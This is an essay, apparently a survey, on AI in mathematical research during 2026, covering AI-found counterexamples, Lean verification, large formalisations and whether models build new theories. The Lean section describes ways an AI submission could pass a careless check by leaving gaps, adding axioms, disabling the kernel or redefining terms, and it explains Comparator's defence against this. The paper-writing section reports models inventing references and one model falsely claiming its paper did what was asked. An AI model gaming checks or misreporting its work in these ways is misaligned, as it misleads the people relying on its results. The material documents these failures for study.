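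Gowers compares it with a 1981 result by Efim Gluskin about symmetric convex shapes in n dimensions, such as the square and the disc in two dimensions. The distance between two shapes measures how different they are. It is the factor by which one shape, placed inside the other, must grow to cover it, after being stretched or sheared to get the best fit. A disc that just fits inside a square must grow by a factor of √2, so the distance between them is √2. Mathematicians knew that the distance between two n-dimensional shapes is never more than n, but not whether it could come anywhere near n. Gluskin showed that it could by choosing shapes at random.

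Stated formally, the two results look much the same:

- Vinogradov: there is a number N such that, for every odd n above N, there are three primes that add up to n.
- Gluskin: there is a positive constant c such that, for every n, there are two n-dimensional shapes at distance at least cn.

Gluskin's result is clearly an example, though. Gowers suggests that the difference lies in the role of n. Two shapes of dimension n are easy to find, and the challenge is to get them far apart. With primes, the whole challenge is to make them add up to exactly n. Whether a result counts as an example therefore depends on what makes it difficult, which can't be determined from its logical form.

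Another reason he doubts that LLMs have a special gift for examples is that almost every proof involves finding something. A mathematician who wants to show that all objects with property P also have property Q may look for an intermediate property R that follows from P and implies Q. Someone attempting a proof by induction may look for a stronger statement that is easier to carry from each case to the next. If LLMs were good at finding things in general, they should also be good at proving general theorems. They were good at this, but by early August their best theorems were mostly less impressive than their best counterexamples.

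Gowers therefore looks for an explanation in how LLMs work. They can draw on a great deal of mathematics, and they are fast enough to make many failed attempts. That should suit them to problems best solved by trying many ideas, none of them very new, until one works. Experts' reactions gave him some support. Several were amazed at first that an LLM had solved a problem, then realised that its approach wasn't very novel and that a suitable human expert could have found it with the right small hint.

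Some ways of finding examples fit this style better than others. One can test a stock of standard examples, or choose an object at random and show that it probably works, as Gluskin did. Other methods work only for somebody who can judge whether an attempt is getting closer. One can leave most of an object unspecified, start proving that it has the required property, and add conditions as the proof requires them. One can also make a guess, diagnose why it fails and correct it.

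Gowers calls this ability a "nose", and thought LLMs didn't yet have it to the same degree as people. GPT-5.6 Pro often replied that it couldn't answer his question but had reduced it to a narrower, more precise one. These reductions sounded promising at first, but after five of them there was no obvious progress. He offers two reasons why LLMs might not develop a nose on their own. Published proofs leave out the failed attempts, so a model has few examples to learn from. A system that can run a huge search also has less need to give up on bad ideas early.

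At the end of the post he says he expects fast progress, and he makes no claim about what LLMs will never do. He thinks that if people keep an advantage anywhere, it will be on problems where the possible approaches branch so often and run so deep that even a computer must discard most of them unexplored. He would be convinced that models had overcome this if one produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which concerns large sets of points with no three in a line. Its method was unlike anything he had considered, yet other mathematicians quickly put it to use.

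### General theorems since August

Gowers's starting point did not hold for long. In October, OpenAI's model proved a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the primes are distributed, all have real part exactly 1/2. The model showed that none has real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where these zeros could lie. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis, as djbinder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, so the most famous result found with AI is now a general theorem.

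General theorems are common among less famous results too. Of the 510 problems that *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* lists as fully resolved, 329 ended with a proof of the conjecture and 181 with a disproof. Even the label "disproof" can mislead, because disproving a conjecture can require proving a general theorem. GPT-6 Astra did this for a conjecture by Erdős and two colleagues, who suspected that an infinite graph can be very nearly bipartite and still need infinitely many colours. They measured "nearly" by how many connections one must delete to make any n points of the graph bipartite, and allowed this number to grow with n as slowly as one likes. Astra proved that if it grows slowly enough, three colours are always sufficient. The counterexample is a rate of growth for which the conjecture fails, but the difficulty lies in proving that three colours are sufficient for every graph with that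 rate.

His explanation has held up better than the pattern it was meant to explain. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the topologist Roman Sauer reports being stunned to find his favourite trick in the solutions to two of OpenAI's October problems, which "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a smooth space with an object from the study of dynamical systems. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on the weak form of the Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Both cases fit a system that knows many techniques and tries them where specialists wouldn't.

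There is also some direct evidence that repeated attempts help. Stump and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, given 20 attempts at each Leipzig question, solved 44 of them at least once, but got 19 of those 44 right no more than three times.

This doesn't settle how original the proofs are. Sauer called the two solutions "deeply creative", and people also produce much new mathematics by combining known methods. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the October results, so outsiders can't count the failed attempts behind the others. Even with a complete record, an idea that looks new might come from a paper that no reader remembers.

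### Requests with no single right answer

Pixton thinks models have particular trouble with open-ended requests. Many of his own problems have the form "come up with a good formula for X" or "find a nice description" of some object, instead of "prove or disprove P".

If a question asks for a formula for 1³ + 2³ + … + n³, the sum itself is a correct answer. So is (n(n + 1)/2)², which is much better because it is quick to calculate and shows that the total is always a perfect square. A computer can confirm that the two are equal, but recognising that the second is worth having takes judgement, and deciding when to stop looking for a better one takes more. A model that has learned from problems with checkable answers gets little practice at these judgements.

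Tests of AI mostly leave out such requests. The Leipzig organisers required every question to have a unique, well-defined answer. Adamczewski and Bloom required a conjecture that a model could prove or disprove. This was difficult even for a fairly precise question, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem of finding the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always differ. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, so they replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number. Their test also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply another famous unsolved conjecture, although mathematicians would often accept that as a final answer.

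The evidence for this weakness is therefore mostly testimony such as Pixton's, which comes from one person's work in algebraic geometry. The claim is plausible, but nobody can measure how often AI succeeds until there is a fair way to grade the answers.

### What a Lean check guarantees

Checking a long proof by hand is hard, but Lean can do much of the checking. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step. If it accepts a proof, mathematicians can be almost certain that the formal statement is true, however long or badly written the proof is.

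An AI system may still get a false proof past a careless check. Lean lets authors mark a gap with the word "sorry" and fill it in later, and a submission can also add its own axioms or switch off the kernel's checks. It might also redefine a term in the statement so that the theorem becomes trivial. *FrontierMath Erdős* guards against this with a program called Comparator, which keeps a trusted copy of the conjecture. Comparator accepts a submission only if the statement and every definition behind it are identical to those in the trusted copy, and it runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

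Proof-checking programs cannot determine whether a formal statement means what people intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Anyone who overlooks this may state a different theorem from the one they had in mind. Sometimes the original question is unclear. Erdős's Problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several meanings. The agent that tried 353 statements disproved one reading and proved another, while a third remained open.

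The risk grows when nobody reads the results. The website Left to Solve invites people to use their AI agents on 45,232 open problems, and by 1 December media reports were repeating its total of 2,616 solved. The critical blog post *A Public Experiment in Industrial-Scale Math Proof Production* (Number 10, 2026) objects that many of the machine-accepted proofs address the wrong question. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues raised a similar doubt, noting that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. They were less worried about the weak Riemann hypothesis, whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function.

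DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object more broadly in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and generalising it, and that mechanical checking can't replace this. Their new paper's list of fatal flaws in automated proof includes "specification" (the gap between what one means and what one states formally) and "regress" (the checker itself has to be trusted). Regress seems a minor problem for Lean, because everyone relies on the same small kernel and anyone can rerun it. Specification is a serious problem, but for a famous theorem with a short statement, a few experts can check in an afternoon that the formal version says what was meant.

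Litt doubts that checking formal statements will remain a human job, since he sees no reason why models couldn't do it well. He is more concerned that a formal proof and the paper that accompanies it sometimes differ in ways readers may not notice. Readers can then trust that the theorem is true, but not the paper's explanation of why.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

Until recently, most of modern mathematics had not been formalised in Lean because writing formal proofs took too much work. Two projects in the autumn of 2026 showed how much autoformalisation had reduced that work.

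In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the original proof in the 1990s with Richard Taylor's help, using many deep results by other people. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the Lean version in 11 days.

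The second project dealt with the classification of finite simple groups, which are finite groups that do not break down any further. Each one belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. People wrote the proof in pieces over decades, and it fills about 15,000 pages. On 26 October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, had finished it in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

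Mathematicians had long worried about the classification of finite simple groups because few people knew the whole proof and many of them were near retirement. Lean removes most of that worry. However, the classification takes more care to state than Fermat's Last Theorem, because one has to define every family and all 26 exceptions before saying that the list is complete.

People had already supplied the mathematics in both projects, so the speed shows how well AI can translate and repair arguments, but is little evidence of how well it can find them. It also does not mean that every subject is now equally easy to formalise. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that mathematicians can state a conjecture in Lean only if the library contains the right definitions or they can add them briefly. A proof may also rely on standard results that somebody must formalise first.

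### Finding errors in ordinary proofs

Most mathematics still appears only in ordinary prose, and models can help check it by reading it critically. Some of the best recent data on how well they do this comes from problem collections. Stump and colleagues had an LLM review every submission to the Leipzig benchmark, including the worked solution, and it flagged 16 possible mathematical issues. After the contributors reviewed these, the organisers revised 12 questions, mostly in small ways, and removed three, so few of the flags seem to have been false alarms.

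The review missed the four wrong answers that were found only after models tried the questions again. Solving a problem from scratch can evidently expose a mistake that reading the existing solution does not.

An AI-assisted review of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and Epoch eventually revised or removed 42%. Specialists had written the problems, and models had been tested on them for over a year. People clearly miss many errors that AI can help to find.

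A long research proof is harder to review than a problem with a short answer, so these figures may not apply to it. For example, Aletheia's Verifier approved a fatally flawed argument in First Proof. Measuring how many errors a model misses requires proofs whose errors are known, and formalisation is beginning to supply them. Axiom Math's agents found mistakes in the classification that human readers had missed for decades. Researchers could now give a model the original papers, without the Lean version, and count how many of these mistakes it finds.

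## Building new theories

The computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and of the classification of finite simple groups start from definitions that people invented decades earlier. Inventing such definitions is central to building a theory. A new theory introduces objects that mathematicians had not studied before, or had seen only in special cases. Good definitions shorten later proofs and let mathematicians ask questions they previously had no way to state.

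Bessis, a former academic mathematician who founded a machine-learning company, says the theorem he considers his second best takes only a few pages of fairly simple group theory to prove. He says the hard part was sensing that some theorem of this kind ought to exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. One of those definitions also helped him settle a classical conjecture, and a 700-page book later used his terminology.

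### Schemes

Algebraic geometry is the study of shapes defined by equations, such as the circle x² + y² = 1. By the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians knew they could reconstruct such a shape from the functions on it, which are expressions in x and y that give a number at every point. Each point corresponds to the set of functions that equal zero there.

Around 1960, Alexander Grothendieck reversed this procedure. The functions on a shape form a ring, which means that any two of them can be added, subtracted or multiplied to give another. Grothendieck started with any ring in which the order of multiplication makes no difference, and treated its members as functions on some shape, even if nobody had a shape in mind. These shapes, and the larger ones made by gluing them together, are called schemes.

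The integers form a ring, so they too must be functions on something. The points of their scheme are the primes, along with one extra point that represents the scheme as a whole. An integer's value at a prime is its remainder when divided by that prime. For example, 15 has the value 1 at 7 and the value 0 at 3 and 5, just as the polynomial (x − 3)(x − 5) is 0 at x = 3 and x = 5. Finding a number's prime factors therefore becomes the same kind of problem as finding where a curve crosses an axis.

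Schemes also keep information that a picture loses. The line y = 1 crosses the parabola y = x² at two points. As the line moves down, the points approach each other, and at y = 0 they merge. The merged point is given by x² = 0, which has the same single solution as x = 0. But the two equations define different schemes, because on the first scheme the function x isn't zero even though its square is. That scheme still counts as two points, so a proof about lines that cross the parabola doesn't need a separate case for the line that only touches it.

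The theory's great success was in solving a problem posed before the theory existed. The equation y² = x³ − x has seven solutions if one keeps only remainders on division by 5. For almost every prime p, the number of solutions in remainders on division by p differs from p by at most 2√p. The 2 reflects the shape of the equation's complex solutions, which form a surface with one hole, like a doughnut's. For a surface with two holes, the bound would be 4√p. In 1949 André Weil conjectured that something similar holds in every dimension, but nobody had a general definition of a hole that made sense for a finite set of separate points. Grothendieck and his colleagues used schemes to construct one, and Pierre Deligne completed the proof of Weil's conjectures in 1974.

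Mathematicians could also ask questions that would have been meaningless before, such as what dimension the whole numbers have. In the simplest sense they have dimension one, like a curve. In a subtler sense, they resemble a three-dimensional space in which the primes are knots.

Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal in 2018 and introduced another influential kind of geometric object, perfectoid spaces, says that he cares most about definitions. But in a passage that Bessis quotes, he adds that mathematicians cannot find the right definitions "by pure thought" and have to find problems where progress depends on a new concept. Weil's conjectures were such problems. If Scholze is right, a machine that solves enough hard problems may eventually have to invent new concepts.

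### New ideas that fall short of a theory

A proof can contain a new idea without creating a theory. In July 2026 an LLM proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about graphs. The corners and edges of a cube form a graph, and the outlines of its six faces are loops that together use every edge exactly twice. The conjecture says that every graph has such a collection of loops, unless removing a single edge would split a connected part of the graph in two. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (Boldt, 2026) describes a short proof that built on earlier work and used "one new and essential trick". Such a trick may amount to a new lemma, but it would begin a theory only if people found that it organised other problems too.

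A proof can also be original by combining known methods in a new way, without introducing a new kind of object. In First Proof's second round, for example, ProofCouncil solved Problem 5, about a randomly fluctuating string, by combining an existing tool for adding up the effects of many short random steps with an otherwise classical argument. Abouzaid and colleagues report that all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, and that it established a stronger intermediate result than the human proof did.

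A construction that refutes a conjecture can also be new without starting a theory. OpenAI's model found arrangements of points with more unit distances than Erdős had thought possible, but it described them using number systems that mathematicians had studied for well over a century.

These distinctions are less sharp than they look. René Descartes combined two known subjects, algebra and geometry, when he used coordinates to describe curves, and the combination transformed both. Bessis was humbled to discover that the concept he considers his most creative was essentially equivalent to a construction that other mathematicians had already made in a distant field. So whether an idea is a theory depends less on what it was built from than on whether people can use it to do other mathematics.

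### How weak AI seems to be

Litt's February 2026 essay *Mathematics in the library of Babel* compares the human and AI solutions in First Proof's first round. In a passage quoted by Bessis, Litt writes that the human authors often developed "useful new objects, terminology, etc." while writing their solutions, whereas the models "usually just plow ahead". Litt also found that the main ideas were usually identifiable in the human proofs but often unclear in the AI ones. One mathematician told Scientific American that the correct AI solutions he had seen had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", presumably because they relied more on calculation than on modern abstractions.

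The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. Most of the questions were lemmas from larger projects, which the authors knew and could borrow objects from. A model received one isolated question and had good reason to answer it as directly as possible. The proofs were also short, so they needed little new terminology. A fairer comparison would give the same isolated lemmas to mathematicians who had never seen the projects.

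In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about that summer's much more impressive results. The essay sorts them into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. It finds that AI had not yet developed "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem, though its two authors expect this to change, probably "sooner rather than later". Their evidence is weaker than it may appear because, by their own account, none of the results required an extensive new theory, so the models may have had little need to build one.

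The published summary of a podcast from 1 September, *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), also lists theory-building among the things models still struggle with. Litt himself was more cautious later that month, saying that models "arguably underperform us".

In the second round of First Proof, no system solved Problem 4, about maps that do not increase area, but ProofCouncil made some progress beyond the existing literature. One referee said its attempt contained some of the ideas in Larry Guth's solution, "but not the most novel idea". We would expect this result if the system were better at using existing ideas than at finding new ones, but it is only one problem.

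On Problem 3, ProofCouncil seems to have found a useful idea without recognising it as a case of a known conjecture. The problem concerns the probabilities p for which a certain inequality always holds. ProofCouncil proved the inequality when p is 1/k for a whole number k, and also when p is 2/k for k of at least 6, which the referees thought was new. Its main tool was a criterion about colourings that, after a trivial change of scale, is a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture gives the minimum number of groups of k numbers from a long list that must have totals of at least zero if the whole list does. ProofCouncil missed the connection, although mathematicians had studied the conjecture since the 1980s and one of their theorems would have settled the problem for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Sontag points out that group theory grew when Arthur Cayley turned Galois's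 permutations into a general concept, and that step also depended on noticing that different things have the same structure.

Since then, AI systems have solved far more important problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release addressed 90 of the 500 leading open problems on a list ranked by AI, and they consider at least three of the results to be at the level of a Fields Medal. Until recently, a solution to a famous conjecture was good evidence that somebody had invented an important new concept. Now either some famous problems needed less theory than mathematicians had assumed, or the new proofs contain concepts that nobody has yet extracted. It is hard to tell which, because most of the October results came without a record of the model's attempts. The Riemann hypothesis is an even harder case. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams,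 2026) reports that its proof came out as 17 million lines of Lean with no paper to explain it. The August verdict may still be right, but it cannot be assumed to apply to the autumn's results.

A model might also help a person build a theory. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes an "AI co-mathematician", a system whose agents assist with a whole research project, from ideas and literature search to theory-building. The paper's evidence of the system's ability is a score of 48% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which does not show that anyone has used the system to build a theory.

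### Can a model discover zero?

Almost no tests measure how well AI builds new theories. Abouzaid and colleagues said in June that they had no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI can produce useful definitions and frameworks, although they consider that work at least as important as proving conjectures. They did ask referees to judge whether each solution contained new ideas or only standard techniques, but a referee who reads a single proof can't know whether its definitions will be useful elsewhere.

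One experiment used zero, a concept whose value nobody disputes. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, trained small language models on 10,000 sums such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, leaving out every sum in which zero was a term or the answer. The training data still included the digit 0 at the end of numbers such as 10 and 20. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 problems in which zero was a number in its own right, such as 3 − 3 or 2 + 6 + 0.

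None of the models learned to handle zero from sums without it, however long they trained. To test a theory that language helps children form new concepts of number, Zeng and colleagues first trained some of the models on a large collection of English web texts, after removing mathematical symbols and all digits except those in dates and times. Learning English didn't help the models discover zero, but a model that had learned English needed about half as many examples to learn it as one that hadn't. With 64 sums containing zero in its training data, a model that had learned English answered more than 60% of the test problems correctly, and with 1,024 such sums it exceeded 90%.

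People took many centuries to go from using zero as a placeholder to calculating with it. The Babylonians used a symbol to mark an empty place inside a number, as 0 does in 101, but did not regard it as a number itself. The Indian mathematician Brahmagupta gave rules for calculating with zero in 628 AD. So it isn't surprising that a small network did not make the same step from 10,000 sums.

The experiment is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The main models had at most 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Two models with about a billion also failed, but even these are tiny by current standards. The models had to answer without first working through the problem in writing, and nobody asked them to propose a new number. A reasoning model might work out that 3 − 3 has no answer among the numbers it was trained on and introduce a symbol for one. Zeng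 and colleagues suggest testing larger models and models that reason in steps. Those tests would be more informative, but it would be hard to train a large model on enough text while keeping the concept of zero out of it.

Zeng and colleagues also discuss a philosophical argument that would rule out such discoveries. Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a concept more powerful than the ones they already have, because they could not formulate a hypothesis that uses it. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes a related "vocabulary gap" in AI, meaning that current models inherit their concepts from their training data instead of creating new ones.

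Whatever its merits in psychology, Fodor's argument has little force against mathematical definitions. One can define a group, and with more effort a scheme, in terms of sets and functions, so a model that can work with sets and functions already has the vocabulary it needs. The hard part is choosing a worthwhile definition from endless possibilities. Whether models can do this is a separate question, and *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) describes it as an open question whether they can form new abstractions or only recombine existing ones.

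### An AI trained in Babylon

In *All the math we will not see* (2026), Alessandro Della Corte of the University of Camerino gives a historical reason to doubt that AI could take over this work. He imagines that Babylon in 600 BC had today's AI, but only Babylonian, Egyptian and other pre-Greek mathematics to train it on. He doubts that anyone would expect this AI to produce Archimedes' results about floating solids, or an AI trained on the mathematics of 1550 to produce forcing, the method Paul Cohen invented in 1963 to show that the usual axioms of set theory cannot settle certain questions.

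Della Corte's explanation is that mathematics is a cultural and historical process rather than an extrapolation from what came before. It also depends on practical needs, changing tastes and what mathematicians agree to accept. Yet many people who would accept this about the mathematics of 1550 are confident that AI could replace mathematicians now. He thinks they make this mistake because they can't see what future mathematics will look like, and so underestimate how far away it is.

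Della Corte calls the historical discoveries "enormously improbable" rather than impossible for such an AI, and accepts that AI may one day propose meaningful new paradigms. He argues that these would be the AI's own mathematics and no substitute for what people would otherwise have created.

The Babylonian example is persuasive partly because the comparison is uneven. No Babylonian would have invented forcing either, since it took people more than two thousand years, with each generation able to learn from the previous one. A fair comparison would let the AI do a similar amount of work and learn from its own results. The surviving mathematics from before the Greeks is also far too little text to train a modern model, so a failure might only reflect the lack of training data.

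Judging an AI by whether it would create forcing, or any other particular theory, has a further problem. Each theory that people created may have been very unlikely in advance, but an AI could still be likely to create some good theory. Della Corte's claim that AI would not reproduce our mathematics is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that it would produce nothing comparable.

It is also debatable how far mathematics depends on historical accident. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky both invented non-Euclidean geometry. But each pair had inherited much the same mathematics, so these coincidences show only that discoveries can be fairly predictable once the groundwork exists. Bessis's experience is more telling, because he and the other mathematicians arrived at the same concept from different subjects and for different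 reasons. If useful concepts can be reached in many ways, an AI might find some of them in its own way.

Della Corte's strongest premise concerns three ingredients of mathematics: existing mathematics, stimuli from the outside world, and the internal labour of whoever is doing the work. Compared with a person, an AI has vastly more existing mathematics to draw on and almost no outside stimuli. Map-making contributed to differential geometry and the study of heat led to Fourier analysis, but schemes and forcing came mostly from problems within mathematics, so a shortage of outside stimuli wouldn't prevent every kind of theory. AI systems can also run experiments on a computer, and people bring them problems from science and engineering. Della Corte concedes that we know very little about internal labour, which makes it difficult to argue that a machine's version could not produce theories.

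His worry about diversity still stands despite these objections. If nearly everyone used similar models at every stage of their education and research, mathematics might become more uniform even if the models built excellent theories. In a comment on the essay, Dominique Manchon adds that AI output is now part of the mathematics that later work builds on, and expects poor output to lower the quality of that mathematics. But good machine-made definitions could also accumulate, much as human ones did.

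Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, makes the opposite forecast. He says that mathematicians find good definitions and create theories as well as solve hard problems, but he thinks AI will "pretty soon" be at least as creative as the most creative living mathematicians. His evidence is the general speed of progress, and he gives no example of a theory a machine has built. Progress in solving problems makes progress in theory-building more likely, but it's uncertain how much of the ability carries over.

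### Small definitions inside long proofs

Litt argues that models already build theory on a small scale inside long proofs, contrary to the view that theory-building is beyond AI. A long proof needs names for recurring objects and general statements about them, and whoever writes it has to choose which ones to introduce.

The second round of First Proof contains a modest example of theory building. For the second half of Problem 2, about paper Möbius bands, ProofCouncil had to show how to make a certain band out of triangles, and its six-triangle version surprised the referees. People working on such problems normally rely on diagrams, but ProofCouncil had none, so it needed a way to describe the folded paper in words and symbols. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the notation was "surprisingly comprehensible" and that the referees were impressed once they had worked through it. A different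 system's solution to Problem 1 introduced notation that the referees found unnecessary, so a model can also invent terms without making anything clearer.

A definition that serves one proof may be useless for the next. This became a practical problem in early 2026, when Math Inc used AI to formalise Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing, for which she won a Fields Medal in 2022. Viazovska had found the densest way to pack identical spheres in eight dimensions and then, with collaborators, in 24. Math Inc's version ran to about 200,000 lines of Lean. Many maintainers of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, objected to it. Bessis explains that it had no intelligible interface, meaning clear, general definitions and theorems that other people could build on.

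Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician who works on formalisation, calls the missing step canonisation: turning a formal proof written for one purpose into general, reusable mathematics that fits with the rest of a library. This can change the definitions and sometimes the theorem itself. Suppose a proof uses a fact about spheres in eight dimensions. A library would normally want the fact for every dimension, stated in terms that are also useful to people working on other topics. Someone has to decide how general to make it, since a statement that is too general can be as awkward to use as one that is too narrow. This is theory-building on a small scale, and Bessis judged in the first half of 2026 that AI's ability to do it "barely exceed[ed] zero". He gave no measurements, and models have since become much better at formalisation, so his judgement needs to be checked again.

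*Mathematics for and by human cognition* describes a similar problem in programming. LLMs often write the same functionality repeatedly where a programmer would write it once and reuse it, and researchers have proposed ways to reorganise the code afterwards. People need abstractions partly because they can keep so little in mind at once. A machine that can handle a long, repetitive proof has less need for a definition that would shorten it, but its search is still limited, so good definitions would help it too. Sontag suspects that AI systems will have to build and maintain conceptual frameworks before they can answer some questions, because people did not create the existing frameworks on demand.

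Litt's reply shows that there is no clear line between proving theorems and building theories, and that models have begun to do both. But inventing notation for one proof requires much less foresight than inventing schemes, which mattered because thousands of other people found uses for them.

### What would count as a theory

In the clearest case of autonomous theory-building, a system given only a broad subject would introduce a concept nobody had suggested to it and prove the basic theorems about it. Mathematicians would then use the concept to solve problems it wasn't designed for, or to ask new questions they thought worth answering. Somebody would also have to search other fields for equivalent ideas, as Bessis's discovery about his own concept shows. Solving a famous problem would not be enough by itself, even if the proof introduced many new definitions.

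*Beyond Fixed Representations* offers a way to measure part of theory building. It values a new concept by how much it shortens the descriptions of other things. For example, a definition that takes 50 lines to state and saves three lines in every proof that uses it shortens the total text once 17 proofs use it. Because any search has a limited budget, the paper measures each problem by the length of the shortest solution that a system can find within the budget, and treats the length as infinite if the system finds none. A good new concept lets the system solve some of the problems it previously could not solve within the budget.

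AI makes it practical to test whether a definition invented by a model is useful. People who had not seen the definition would choose a set of unsolved problems in the same subject. Researchers would then give one group of identical models the definition and its basic theorems, give another group only the existing literature, and allow both the same amount of computing. If the first group solved clearly more problems, the definition would have proved useful. A powerful lemma could also pass this test, so researchers would still have to ask whether the definition led to new questions. The test would also measure usefulness only to machines, and people might find the same definition useless or impossible to understand.

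Recognition by mathematicians usually takes longer. Sontag observes that abstractions often come decades before their applications. Schemes took about 14 years to yield a complete proof of Weil's conjectures. Theories that immediately solve an existing problem are recognized fastest. Scholze introduced perfectoid spaces in 2011 and used them at once to prove new cases of one of Deligne's conjectures, and other mathematicians took them up within a few years. A machine-made theory with an equally striking first application might be accepted about as fast, if somebody could explain it. Without such an application, a good definition in one of the October papers could be taken for a technical detail for years, until someone needed it for something else.

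## Writing mathematics for people to understand

Readers are less likely to overlook a good definition in a technical paper if somebody explains what it is for. Mathematicians write several kinds of text, and some explain much more than others. A checkable proof contains every step, so that a person or a program can confirm the theorem. In a readable research paper, the author also states what is new, credits earlier work and points out the step on which everything depends. A survey or textbook brings many results together, usually with simpler proofs than the originals. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, wants mathematicians to recognise a further kind, the "motivated explanation", which he defines in *If math is more than proof* (2026) as work that mainly answers the question "how would you think of that?"

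### A correct proof without a reason

Some fractions, such as 1, 7/5 and 141/100, have squares less than 2. There is no largest fraction of this kind. To prove it, take any positive fraction p whose square is less than 2, and let q = (2p + 2)/(p + 2). Then

q − p = (2 − p²)/(p + 2) and 2 − q² = 2(2 − p²)/(p + 2)².

Both right-hand sides are positive, so q is a larger fraction whose square is still less than 2.

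The proof is complete, and anyone who remembers school algebra can check it, but it doesn't explain where (2p + 2)/(p + 2) came from. People write this way too, and Walter Rudin's *Principles of Mathematical Analysis*, which generations of students have used, has essentially this argument in its opening pages.

In a motivated explanation, the formula would come at the end. Since p is too small, we want to add something to it. An obvious amount to try is the shortfall in its square, 2 − p², but if p is 1 this takes us to 2, which is too big. The exact amount missing is √2 − p, which equals (2 − p²)/(√2 + p). We can't add that, because √2 isn't a fraction. But if we replace the √2 in the denominator with 2, which is slightly larger, we get a fraction slightly smaller than the missing amount. Adding it brings us closer to √2 without overshooting, and the result simplifies to (2p + 2)/(p + 2).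 The reader can also see that there was nothing special about 2, since 3/2 would have worked too and brought us closer.

This follows Sanderson's description closely. He writes that definitions come at the start of a proof but in the middle of a motivated explanation, once the problem they solve is clear. The writer may begin with a wrong idea, as long as the reader can see why somebody would try it. Michael Nielsen uses the name "discovery fiction" for a story of this kind, in which each simple attempt fails and the next one repairs it. The writer should also explain why the theorem is worth stating. Here, the theorem shows that the fractions have a gap where √2 should be, which is one reason mathematicians need the real numbers.

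### Complaints about AI write-ups

AI systems are very good at producing checkable proofs, and most complaints are about other aspects of their writing. In First Proof, Litt often couldn't identify the main idea of an AI solution, and referees complained that such solutions laboured over routine steps and hurried past the hardest one. Panidapu reports that Tao made a similar observation, that an LLM may give a deep inequality no more space than an obvious simplification. A mathematician might point out where else the inequality could be useful. Readers use such remarks, and the length of a passage, to work out what matters, so an evenly paced proof is harder to learn from even if every line is clear.

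First Proof's referees were grading correctness and commented on style only incidentally. *Can LLMs Write Mathematics Papers?* (Hart, September 2025) looks more closely at how AI systems write a whole paper. Hart asked ChatGPT 5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to write a short paper on reservoir computing. This method predicts a changing system by feeding measurements of it into a second system, the reservoir, and learning to read predictions from the reservoir's state.

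Each model received two published papers for background and then three prompts, one at a time. It had to work out how random noise in the measurements affects the reservoir in the long run, then write code to compare two reservoir designs on a standard chaotic system, and then write the finished paper. Hart then wrote comments on each paper, as a referee would, and asked for a second draft.

All four models derived the formula more or less correctly, and their code ran without repairs. The writing was less reliable. Gemini left most of its symbols undefined and skipped much of the calculation. ChatGPT only sketched a proof. Grok described a function as "generic", a condition that mattered in one of the background papers but had no role in Grok's own paper, so it had probably copied the word. None mentioned that their argument required running the measured system backwards, which isn't always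 possible.

Some faults were in the content rather than the style. Claude wrote that its approach benefited from a theorem about approximating any function, but the version it programmed was too simple for the theorem to apply. Gemini described one reservoir in its theory but used a different one in its experiment, without saying so. Claude and ChatGPT also invented the authors, dates and titles of their references. Gemini gave no references and listed itself as the sole author.

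The second drafts were better. Gemini defined its terms and produced a clear proof, and the invented references disappeared. But ChatGPT's longer derivation relied on a new symbol it never defined. When asked to connect its findings to the literature, Grok added a sentence claiming that the paper did so.

Hart thought the papers were not far from what a mathematician might produce in a few hours. He was the only judge and knew which model had written each paper. He had also co-written both background papers, which made him unusually able to notice mistakes and perhaps harder to please. All four models were more than a year old by December 2026, so the experiment is more useful for identifying kinds of faults than for estimating how common they still are.

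### Rewriting the 3SUM proof

People have begun to repair AI proofs themselves. The best-documented case involves two problems that computer science students learn early. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, as −7, 1 and 6 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The second, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest distance between every pair of n towns, given the length of each direct road. The textbook method takes about n³ steps.

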